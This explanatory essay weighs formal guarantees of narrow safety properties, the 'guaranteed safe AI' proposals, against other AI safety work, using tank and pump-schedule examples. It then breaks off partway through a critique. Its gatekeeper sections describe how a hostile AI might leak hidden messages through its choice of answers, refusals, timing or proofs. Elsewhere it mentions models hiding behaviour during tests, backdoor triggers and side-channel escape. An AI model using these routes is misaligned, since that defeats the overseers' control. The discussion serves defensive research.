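# Are formal guarantees over narrow safety properties a better use of research effort than other AI safety approaches?

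## What a formal guarantee is and what the question asks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as described, satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the description allows. Engineers use it for operating-system kernels, compilers and aircraft controllers, where a rare fault can be very expensive. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and some of its researchers want to prove that an AI system, or the software and machines around it, has particular safety properties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals their usual name, guaranteed safe AI, often shortened to GSAI. Critics reply that the provable properties are narrow, that the worst risks lie elsewhere, and that the same researchers would do more good on other work. Judging that dispute requires a fairly exact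 idea of what a proof about a system establishes, which can be explained with the example of a water tank.

### A proof about a water tank

A tank holds 100 litres. Water enters through a valve at up to 5 litres a second, at a rate that can vary in any way within that limit, and people draw it off at the bottom as they please. A sensor reads the level. When the level reaches 85 litres, a controller starts to close the valve, which takes 2 seconds to shut, and reopens it only once the level is back under 85. The owner wants the level never to pass 95 litres.

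An engineer could test this by filling the tank at 1 litre a second, then at 2, then at 5, and checking where the water stops each time. If it stops at or below 95 in all of a thousand runs, that is decent evidence, but the supply could rise and fall in endlessly many ways, and the engineer has tried only some of them.

The proof instead uses the worst case, in which water keeps coming at the full rate for the 2 seconds the valve needs. That adds 5 × 2 = 10 litres, which brings the total from 85 to 95 litres.

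To prove this for any number of openings and closings, we can add to the current level 5 litres for every second the valve still needs to shut (2 seconds if it is open, none if it is shut). If the valve starts open with the level at or below 85, this sum is at most 95. While the valve is closing, the level rises by at most 5 litres a second and the added part shrinks by exactly 5 litres a second, so the sum cannot grow. Once the valve is shut, no water enters. The controller reopens it only below 85, which again puts the sum below 95. The sum therefore never passes 95, and neither does the level, since it is never larger than the sum.

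Logicians call a statement like this an inductive invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and no step the system can take makes it false. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) applies the same two checks to a tank with an alarm level and an overflow level. Tanks are a standard example in this area of computer science. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) describe a version they call "classical". Its controller sets the flow once per time interval and may never choose more than the free space divided by the length of the interval.

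The argument covers every pattern of inflow because it does not depend on any particular one. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, make the general point that verification can show that bugs are absent, while testing can only show that they are present.

### What the proof takes for granted

A formal guarantee is the result of such a proof, and it holds only if its stated assumptions are true. The tank proof relies on several assumptions, and the same arithmetic shows what happens when each one fails.

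| The proof assumes that | Suppose instead that | Then |
|---|---|---|
| inflow never exceeds 5 litres a second | it reaches 8 | 85 + 16 = 101, and the tank overflows |
| the valve shuts within 2 seconds | it jams open | at full flow the tank is full 3 seconds after the 85-litre mark |
| the sensor reads the true level | it reads 10 litres low | closing starts at a true 95, and 95 + 10 = 105 |
| the controller reacts at once | it checks the level once a second | closing may start as late as 90, and the level can reach 100 |
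| water enters only through the valve | rain gets in | the level keeps rising after the valve has shut |

None of these failures is a mistake in the proof. The mathematics stays correct and the floor gets wet.

Something similar happened on a far larger scale at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005, while a tank was filling with petrol. According to the Competent Authority's official account, *Buncefield*, the level gauge stuck at 3.05 in the morning while the tank kept filling. An independent switch should then have shut off the supply, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, the vapour ignited, and more than 40 people were injured.

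Nobody had proved anything about that tank, but a proof like the one above would have assumed a true gauge, a working shut-off and a known maximum inflow. The proof would have been valid but would not have kept the petrol in. It could have given somebody a short list of assumptions to check, including the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months.

A specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do or avoid. For the tank, it is "the level never passes 95 litres." This is a poor description of what the owner wants, because a controller that never opens the valve satisfies it but leaves the tank dry. The difference between a specification and what people wanted from it is called the specification gap.

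*HyPLC* (2019) describes a tool that translates industrial controller code into a form a theorem prover can handle. Its specification for a water-treatment testbed is more careful, requiring water levels to stay above a lower threshold as well as below an upper one. The existing controller code did not meet this specification. In one failing case, the first tank had no flow in and a large flow out, which would have drained it. The researchers then tightened the conditions under which the controller acts, proved the corrected version safe, and translated it back into code that could run on the controller.

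AI-written software has made the specification gap a practical problem. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and proposes that AI should translate informal requests into checkable specifications. A proof can show that the program meets its specification, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification matches what the user meant, by reading it, trying examples, or testing. This is one reason the seL4 developers still test code they have proved correct, since the tests show whether the specified behaviour is what they intended.

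The description of the valve, inflow and sensor is the world model, which is the formal description of the system's surroundings. It need not be exact, as long as it allows everything that can really happen. The tank's model lets the inflow vary in any way between 0 and 5 litres a second, although the real supply may never go above 4 and may follow a regular daily pattern. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and a proof made in it also holds in reality.

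If the engineer cautiously allows for 50 litres a second, the proof fails even though the tank is safe. The opposite error is to leave out something that can happen, which makes the model unsound. One of seL4's proofs concerns confidentiality, meaning that programs cannot learn each other's secrets. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware model behind that proof does not include every channel through which information can leak. The model leaves out timing, for example, so the proof does not rule out a program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

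The tank proof is short enough for a reader to check by eye. Proofs about real software are far too long for that, so people use a proof checker, a program that checks every step. The best known is Lean. Its checking is very reliable, but it shows only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Lean's reference manual describes an extra tool, called comparator, for cases where a proof's author might be trying to cheat. Comparator replays the proof outside the reach of the author's code and confirms that the theorem proved is the one originally posed. The tool's documentation lists what users must still trust, including the correctness of Lean's core and of the sandbox that contains the submitted code.

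The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right, without itself being proved, for the guarantee to hold. For seL4, it includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware, which must work as its makers describe. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on these assumptions, which they say are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker.

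In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality, with a substantial gap between each and the next. For the tank, the property is that the floor stays dry, the specification is the 95-litre rule, the implementation is the controller's code, and reality is the metal and the water. The proof connects the specification to the implementation, but engineers have to use other means to connect the property to the specification and the implementation to reality.

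### From the tank to AI

The GSAI proposals have the same structure as the tank proof. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification within the model. They need the world model because most kinds of safety depend on what happens in the world. The claim "the controller sends the close command when the reading is 85" relates an input to an output, so one can prove it without knowing anything about water. Proving that the tank does not overflow requires a model of the tank and the water in it.

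The certificate can be probabilistic. A verifier may prove only that the probability of a violation stays below some figure, and the calculation can include uncertainty about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which a proof covers n steps and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof itself is flawless in both cases.

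People are the hardest thing to model. The paper suggests handling them like the water supply in the tank proof, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, without predicting which one will occur.

The main device for making a powerful AI safe to use in this way is the gatekeeper, a barrier that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) made the gatekeeper the centre of a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The AI has to find both the solution and the proof, while the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker for ordinary formal proofs can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

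Suppose the tank's owner asks a large AI model for a controller that stores more water. The model proposes one that measures the inflow and starts closing at 95 litres minus twice the measured rate. At 2 litres a second, it starts closing at 91 litres instead of 85. It passes every test with a steady inflow, because the level then stops at exactly 95. But in the world model, the inflow can jump. If it goes from 2 to 5 litres a second just as the level reaches 91, the tank ends at 101. No valid proof exists for this controller, so the gatekeeper rejects it and the old 85-litre rule stays in force.

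The gatekeeper reached the right decision without any information about the AI model that made the proposal, so it did not matter whether the model had made a mistake or meant to flood the building. Despite the phrase "provably safe AI", the proof in most GSAI proposals is about the AI's output, or about the machines and software around the AI, and not about the large model itself. Large models are networks of billions of numbers, and Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk already mentioned, calls reasoning formally about them "completely intractable". GSAI's proponents mostly design their systems to avoid this problem. But researchers do prove things about small neural networks, and Dalrymple's original plan included adapting a large model into a controller network that a verifier could handle. A gatekeeper does not change a model's bad aims, but it does remove one way of acting on them.

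This is also why the properties are narrow. A narrow property is one precisely stated thing that a system must always or never do, rather than safety in general. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. They contrast these with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Specifying that would require a definition of harm, which is vague at the edges, and a very detailed model of what happens when people act on what they read. Their scale of ambition for specifications runs up to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. The dispute here is about the lower and middle parts of that scale, where people can write the specification down.

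### What the question asks

Research on formal guarantees competes for people and money with several other approaches. Alignment training adjusts a model, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer, to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out which structures inside a trained network produce which behaviour. Evaluators test a model on a finite set of questions, or have skilled users try to provoke its worst outputs, and estimate from the results how it will behave after release. In oversight, people and other AI systems watch a model's work as it happens and step in when something looks wrong.

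Given that proofs are of some use, the question is whether one more researcher or pound would reduce the harm from AI more if it went to proving narrow properties than if it went to the best of these alternatives. The reduction in harm from that extra researcher or pound is its marginal value, and the reduction that the best alternative would have achieved is the opportunity cost of the proof work.

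Marginal value can differ wildly from the value of a field as a whole. Take two invented fields. One has 500 researchers and has prevented a great many accidents, but people are already working on all its good problems, and the 501st would mostly repeat what others are doing. The other has 20 researchers and little to show so far, and a 21st could take up an important problem that nobody has touched. The first field is worth more in total and the second is the better place to go next. (It can also turn out that the second field is small because its problems are hopeless. Size alone does not settle it.)

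This distinction removes some of the apparent disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues describe proofs, testing and interpretability as a portfolio of complementary efforts. Hatfield-Dodds, who criticizes the claims made for proofs, also likes formal verification and wants a portfolio. They disagree about what to add to it. Dalrymple and colleagues end the GSAI paper by asking for substantially more attention and resources than the approach receives, while Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the time that goes into world models spent directly on threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and why. Both positions are about where effort should go at the margin, and agreeing on a portfolio doesn't decide between them.

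The neglect of formal guarantees doesn't settle the question either. Dalrymple argued in 2024 that very little research effort was going into quantitative guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety. Neglect can be a reason to put more effort into a field, since the first people to work on it often find the easiest gains. But Dalrymple also said this field was neglected because most people thought such guarantees were impossible or impracticable, and if they were right, they had good reason to work on other things.

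The answer also depends on who is asking. For the research field as a whole, the answer would be a share of effort rather than a yes or no, because the returns to any approach fall as more people work on it. A funder has the smaller decision of where to put the money it can move, and has to consider what others will pay for anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the ARIA programme's plan, Ammann described moving £18 million from machine-learning work to modelling and verification tools. That was a decision of this smaller kind, but it was between two parts of a single programme, so it is little evidence about whether either part is a better use of effort than interpretability.

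When an individual chooses what to work on, their skills can outweigh every other consideration. Someone with ten years' experience of proof assistants may add a lot to a verified kernel and very little, at first, to the study of neural networks, while the reverse may well be true of a machine-learning engineer. The two could agree about how the field should divide its effort and still be right to take different jobs.

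## The case for proofs, in its strong and its modest form

Some people who want more work on formal guarantees believe that only proof can keep a very capable AI under control. Others make the weaker claim that proofs do certain jobs better than anything else, and that someone should do those jobs. How much is lost by moving researchers from other safety work to proofs depends a good deal on who is right. If every other approach is bound to fail, moving a researcher from interpretability loses almost nothing. But if other approaches also reduce the danger, each proof project has to be compared with them on the specific job it is meant to do.

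### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for the strong view. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they subtitle the paper "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it keeps some safety property, there must be a way to make it break that property.
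2. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.
3. If the AI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will use what it finds.
4. People therefore need machines and software for which a safety proof exists.

They also explain why somebody should write the proof and check it. Without a checked proof, people have to rely on beliefs and evidence about whether a system is safe, and a clever adversary can manipulate both. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

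Tegmark and Omohundro derive the claim about finite computers from a theorem of Gödel's, but a simpler argument also works. A finite computer can reach only finitely many states, so in principle they can all be listed. If one of them breaks the safety rule, the route to that state is an attack, and if none does, the list is a proof that the rule holds.

But the list can be extremely long. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A proof can therefore exist that nobody will ever be able to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw. The argument needs a more empirical premise, which Omohundro later supplied in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025): a complex system with no proof of its safety is very likely to be unsafe. This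 is plausible, given how often people find security holes in ordinary software, but it is a generalization about how people build things and lacks the certainty that the appeal to Gödel seemed to provide.

Omohundro partly answers the problem of proofs that can't be found. In a reply to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of the whole approach, he wrote that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Proving a property may be routine for a program written with that proof in mind, even if it may be hopeless for an arbitrary program. The tank controller took a paragraph to verify because it followed one simple rule.

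The strong view would require an enormous building project. Tegmark and Omohundro want processors that run only code that comes with a proof. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AGI, the factories that make the chips, and their supply chains. A neural network would do the AGI's learning, and other AI tools would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code that people can prove things about, so the deployed AGI would mostly not be a neural network. On cost, they note that the world economy produces about $105 trillion a year, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

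Even if all this is feasible, "only path" can mean two things. In their abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. This is close to true by definition, since testing and alignment training do not produce guarantees. Later they argue that proof is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. This much stronger claim doesn't follow from the first.

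Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. One programme has a 2 per cent chance of finishing a fully proved infrastructure in time, which would remove the risk completely. Another is certain to produce better monitoring, which would cut the risk to 9 per cent. The proof programme lowers the expected risk by 0.2 percentage points and the monitoring programme lowers it by 1. These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on them. If the proof programme had a 50 per cent chance of success, it would win easily. But the example shows that an approach can be the better bet without guaranteeing success, which is the natural reply to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people who favour other approaches owe an explanation of how they guarantee it.

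One part of the case for proofs holds even if they aren't the only path to safety. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week. However well a company trains its own model, other people can run a badly behaved one. Alignment training improves only the model that receives it, while a lock on a dangerous machine works against both models.

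### What tests leave open

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing instead of an all-powerful adversary:

1. An AI system that could do very great harm should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and its developers should have to show that it does.
2. A test result supports conclusions only about conditions similar to those of the test.
3. Real conditions will differ, because people will attack the system, because the world will change, and because a misaligned system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over.
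4. Tests alone therefore cannot show that such a system meets the standard.

Their example is a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They suggest this shows that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. If other drivers then get used to driverless cars and begin to cut in front of them, the estimate no longer applies, because the test miles were driven when people were more polite.

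Similarly, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A hostile developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model so well that finding it would be about as hard as breaking a code.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that proof is necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a convincing case for safety can use evidence from tests, theory, or both. They also describe another possible route to a guarantee, which is to extract an understandable set of rules from a trained network and prove things about those rules directly. Their historical comparison supports theory in general more than it supports formal proof. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering brought the figure below 0.4 per cent, but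 bridge engineers relied on both calculation and experience to achieve this.

The same argument could be made against proofs, because a proof depends on assumptions about the world that a change in the world can make false. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on such assumptions, and that a world model at least states them. This is an advantage because people can monitor a stated assumption. A thousand successful test runs would not have identified the limit on inflow, but the world model states it, so the tank's owner can put a meter on the supply pipe and shut a backup valve as soon as the inflow passes 5 litres a second.

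Proponents also make an economic argument. A developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, which is expensive, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip some. But a specification and world model for a power grid can stay the same when the AI changes. If so, others can use the first researchers' work for years, which would raise the marginal value of proof work now. The size of that increase depends on how often the grid itself changes, since somebody then has to update the model.

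### Getting useful work from an AI nobody trusts

Both papers rely on a gatekeeper. In the tank example, it rejected a bad controller, but the larger hope is that a gatekeeper could let people keep getting useful answers from an AI that might be hostile.

Imagine a water company that has to service eight pumps, one a day, without any district losing its supply. The process would go like this:

1. Engineers write a world model, covering which pumps feed which districts and how much water people may draw. They write a specification, for instance that pressure never falls below some minimum. They combine the two into a mathematical statement with a gap in it: "the schedule ___ meets the specification in every case the model allows."
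2. They give this problem to an AI on a computer with no other connection to the outside. The AI can look for an answer in any way it likes.
3. The AI returns a schedule and a proof of the completed statement.
4. A proof checker outside the AI's control checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the gate releases the schedule. If it isn't, nothing comes out and the company plans the work in the usual way.

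This leaves the hard part, finding the proof, to the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length.

But suppose the pumps could safely be serviced in any order. The AI would then choose among 40,320 acceptable schedules, each with a valid proof. That is enough to encode any three-letter word, using a code agreed beforehand with someone outside. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object is called steganography. A long computer program would have room for a far longer message than a list of eight pumps. The AI could also pick the acceptable answer with the worst side effects that nobody thought to rule out in the specification.

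Ammann, a co-author of the GSAI paper, proposes requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the *only* correct one. The AI can then choose only whether to give that answer or decline, which is one bit of information.

Most practical problems have many acceptable answers, so the engineers would have to add preferences until only one remained. A ranked list of tie-breakers does this. The water company might prefer the schedule with the least overtime. Among schedules that tie on overtime, it might prefer the one that leaves the most spare capacity. If some still tie, it takes the one that comes first when the schedules are written as lists of pump numbers and put in numerical order. Two different lists can't tie on this last rule, so exactly one schedule comes out on top. For a proposed schedule *x*, the AI now has to prove two things:

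- *x* meets the specification.
- Every other schedule that meets the specification ranks below *x*.

Two schedules could not both pass, since each would have to rank below the other. So an honest AI and a malicious one must give the same answer, if they answer at all. If the schedule turns out to be harmful, the fault lies in the world model, the specification or the preferences, all of which people wrote and can correct.

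The one-bit limit applies to each question, so an AI that gets a thousand questions could send up to a thousand bits through its pattern of refusals. If it can also choose which of 1,024 seconds to reply in, its timing could carry another 10 bits. A commenter on Ammann's post raised both problems. Engineers could deal with them by limiting the number of questions and releasing every answer at a fixed time. They should also keep the proof behind the gate, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and the choice between them could carry a message. Even then, a hostile AI could do some damage by declining to answer, if people had come to depend on its answers.

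Requiring a unique answer also makes the mathematics harder, because proving that no other schedule beats a given one can be far more difficult than proving that it is acceptable. With eight pumps, a computer can check all 40,320 orders. With 60 pumps there are about 8 × 10^81, so the proof needs a cleverer argument, and there may not be a short one. Ammann therefore allows a weaker version, which limits how much information the AI's choice can carry. If 16 answers remain acceptable, for example, the choice carries at most 4 bits.

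This works only for questions that people can state formally. Another commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover. Dalrymple has suggested that very capable general-purpose chatbots could not be safe until somebody works out how to give an AI human values, but that enormous economic growth doesn't require such chatbots.

### The modest case

In a reply to critics, Ammann makes a much more modest claim than Tegmark and Omohundro do. Ammann argues only that GSAI deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed or that it would solve all of AI risk.

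The reply limits GSAI to systems within a certain range of capability. The least capable systems in this range are already too dangerous for people to use directly, perhaps because they could manipulate their users, copy themselves onto other computers, or improve themselves. Ammann excludes systems capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This upper limit makes sense because a proof that a sealed computer cannot communicate with the outside covers only the kinds of communication in the world model, and an AI that understood physics better than the engineers might find another kind.

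Within this band, GSAI would contain an AI without trying to change its aims. Ammann compares it to AI control, which studies how to get useful work from models that may be misaligned by restricting and monitoring them. To justify the research effort, a gatekeeper therefore has to be better than other ways of containing the same AI, not just better than no containment.

Ammann thinks GSAI suits areas that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots because their safety is so hard to specify.

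Critics also worry that proofs will cover only short periods. Ammann's answer uses two controllers, one advanced and one simple. The advanced controller runs the system as long as a check shows that, over the next couple of steps, the simple controller could still take over and keep the system safe. If the check fails, the simple controller takes over, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. In the water tank, an advanced controller could manage the level as long as the old 85-litre rule could still keep it under 95 litres.

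Ammann hopes that many narrow applications of this sort will add up. For accidents, they do. If ten control systems each cause one serious accident a decade, making nine of them safe prevents nine accidents out of ten. An attacker, however, can choose the tenth system. This is a problem for anyone who combines the modest case with Tegmark and Omohundro's premise about adversaries. If a powerful AI will find any flaw that exists, it will find the one in the tenth system, and the nine proofs help only to the extent that the tenth is a less damaging target. Partial protection is worth much more against an adversary that needs time and effort to find a way in and might be caught while looking.

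In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty (2025) accepts this less ambitious picture and describes proofs as a source of "swiss cheese". Safety engineers use this image for layers of defence that each have holes, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. The holes in a proof are the gap between the specification and the world, and side channels such as a program's timing.

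On this view, much of the value of proofs comes from catching problems that other methods miss. Suppose a company's tests miss one attack in ten, and it adds a second defence that also misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if both miss the same attacks, the second defence adds nothing. Tests tend to miss inputs that nobody tried, while proofs miss whatever breaks their assumptions. A proof may therefore add more to a well-tested system than further testing would, although both can miss the same danger if the same engineers overlooked it in each.

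Dougherty has two main uses for proofs in mind. The first is to make ordinary software and infrastructure harder to attack, which would slow down an AI that had escaped and was trying to seize control. The second is to screen code that an AI submits. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily capable AI could probably still escape through side channels, but is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

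Dougherty has given up on proving things about large neural networks themselves. In one line of research that once looked promising, the work required for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, even for toy problems, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much work. Not everyone in formal methods agrees, and the position paper *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) still includes proofs about trained models among its proposals.

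### How much of the strong case survives

The modest case for proofs is incompatible with the claim that proof is the only path. Tegmark and Omohundro meant their guarantee to hold however intelligent the AI became, but Ammann and Dougherty both expect it to fail at some level of intelligence. If a complete plan needs other defences anyway, a researcher who leaves them to work on proofs gives up something of value. Omohundro, at least, has not moved to the modest case. According to Dougherty, he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully accept a strategy of imperfect layers.

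The argument about tests is partly right. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI to show that they are important. Hatfield-Dodds allowed that different people often make the two arguments, but the complaint is fair against anyone who combines them. Tests are a weak basis for trusting a chatbot, but that justifies funding proofs about power grids only if the proofs also limit what the chatbot can do. Sometimes they would. For example, a gatekeeper on a DNA synthesizer restricts a chatbot that tries to use the machine, even though nobody has proved anything about the chatbot, but it does not stop a chatbot from talking its user into something dangerous.

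The case for the gatekeeper holds up best, because a gatekeeper would be useful even if other approaches succeed, and a company could use one for a single well-specified job. Another of Ammann's arguments, about people who do not trust each other, also doesn't depend on other approaches failing. Anyone can recheck a proof with their own checker, whereas a good test result convinces only those who trust whoever ran the test. Some proofs can be checked without revealing the secrets they depend on, which could help rival companies or the parties to a treaty. They would still need to know that the machine they are dealing with is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes linking the two cryptographically and accepts that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with.

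The word "guaranteed" fits a statement that a schedule meets its specification in every case the model allows, or a proof that the probability of failure in the model is at most 1 per cent. It fits less well for the weakest guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues accept, which include estimates that would become correct if a computer ran for long enough. Someone deciding whether to switch a system on needs a figure that is valid when they decide. Ammann concedes that one cannot rely on such an estimate at any given moment, because the calculation may have missed an important possibility.

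"Guaranteed safe AI" is more misleading as a description of the whole system, because it leaves out both the narrow property and the assumptions. The post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, whose full title adds "Modulo Assumptions", presents driverless cars as a practical near-term application of formal guarantees. A commenter objected to the idea that cars following a certain set of formal driving rules could have accidents only if their sensors were broken. The road might be slipperier than the system estimated, or the system might misread its layout. Neither possibility refutes a proof about the rules, but both matter to a passenger who has heard that the car is provably safe.

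Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection to Ammann, that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if one had a guarantee. This would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one requires monitoring to check whether its conditions still hold. The objection shows how easily "guaranteed" suggests the unconditional kind, even to an expert. Some people who work on GSAI have come to dislike the name for this reason. One called it a misnomer in the comments on Ammann's post, and Dougherty, who now prefers "AI Security via Formal Methods", has rebranded the GSAI newsletter.

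## The objection that proofs neglect the most serious risks

Even if advocates claimed no more for proofs than proofs can deliver, a critic could still object that the work takes good people away from the dangers that matter most. The objection has four premises:

1. Nobody will be able to specify and model the most serious AI risks formally before those risks arrive.
2. Proofs of the properties that people *can* specify leave the most serious risks about as large as before.
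3. The same people and money could reduce those risks in some other way.
4. Reducing the most serious risks is worth more than whatever the proofs would achieve.

If all four premises are true, the people and money should go to the other work. The first three are about feasibility, and evidence could in principle settle them. The fourth is about priorities, and Dickson, who argued against the GSAI proposals at length in 2024, gives it only a few words.

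Suppose a proof project would certainly prevent an attack on a power grid that would kill 1,000 people, while the same money spent on alignment training would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, the alignment work would save 800 of them on average. Someone who counts only people alive today should fund the proofs, while someone who also counts future generations should probably fund the alignment work, even if they agree on every fact.

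### Dickson's five limits

Dickson mostly defends the claim that people can't specify the worst risks in time. Dickson starts, though, by suspecting that proofs of properties like "this drone can't crash" aren't remotely practical, because they would be worth a lot of money and yet Dickson finds no well-known examples.

In the comments gathered as *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies*, Omohundro argues that testing works well enough when nobody is attacking a system and its makers can fix errors as they appear. Chip makers use formal methods more because they can't cheaply repair a chip after selling it. Testing also works less well against attackers, who look for the rare inputs that tests miss. This accounts fairly well for the shortage of proved software, but less well for the lack of a proof about drones, since a patch can't undo the harm after a drone has hit someone.

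Dickson then sets out five limits. The most basic is that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in a physical world that no set of symbols captures exactly. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. For example, engineers verify parts of the software in self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash, because its sensors are noisy and it has to plan from uncertain information.

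Ammann replies that a model must be sound but need not be exact, and mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, which the researchers represented with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody proved a limit on how much the springs could differ from real rubber. Ammann admits this, and suggests a monitor that would switch to a backup controller if the ball moved in a way the model didn't predict, though in table tennis switching too late would only lose a point.

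Omohundro replies that the world's roughly five million bridges rarely fall down because engineers follow well-tested rules. Engineers could write those rules in Lean and prove that a new design obeys them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. A commenter answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could find a design that obeyed every rule and still fell. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attacker. The bridge example is therefore good evidence that proofs could catch careless engineers, but Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs mainly to protect against malicious engineers.

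Part of this disagreement is about how strong a guarantee has to be. Ammann points out that a proof can limit the probability of failure without claiming certainty. Dickson answers that even a 1 per cent chance is too high when a single failure would be a catastrophe and somebody is trying to cause it. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the limit were one in a billion per attempt, the chance of any success in a million attempts would be at most about 0.1 per cent, so a probabilistic guarantee can be very useful if the limit is low enough. Dickson suspects that accepting a probabilistic guarantee would save hardly any work, because even a 50 per cent guarantee would need a very detailed model.

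Most of the threats people worry about are also too complicated to model. Dickson's examples are dangerous DNA and misinformation. For DNA, much depends on which question the proof has to answer. Misinformation is hard to model because a chatbot's reply might end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

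Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots. Omohundro says that critics have reversed his claim. He thinks that if a system really has a safety property, it is worth proving where that is practical, not that formal methods can guarantee any property one might want. He thinks developers shouldn't expose the public to a system when nobody can say what is safe. This is a clear enough rule for deployment, but it would have kept every current chatbot off the market, and somebody would have to enforce it.

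Specification can be this hard even when everything involved is software. A commenter who likes programs that come with proofs noted that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter then asked how one would prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe every way of harming every other system. Omohundro's stated focus on protecting infrastructure suggests proving things about the server instead, which is far easier but has to be done for a great many servers.

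Dickson's third limit is about data. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain in the same detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. One of the researchers thought such a map was unlikely in the next few decades. If predicting what an AI will do to people requires data like this, the prediction won't be ready in time.

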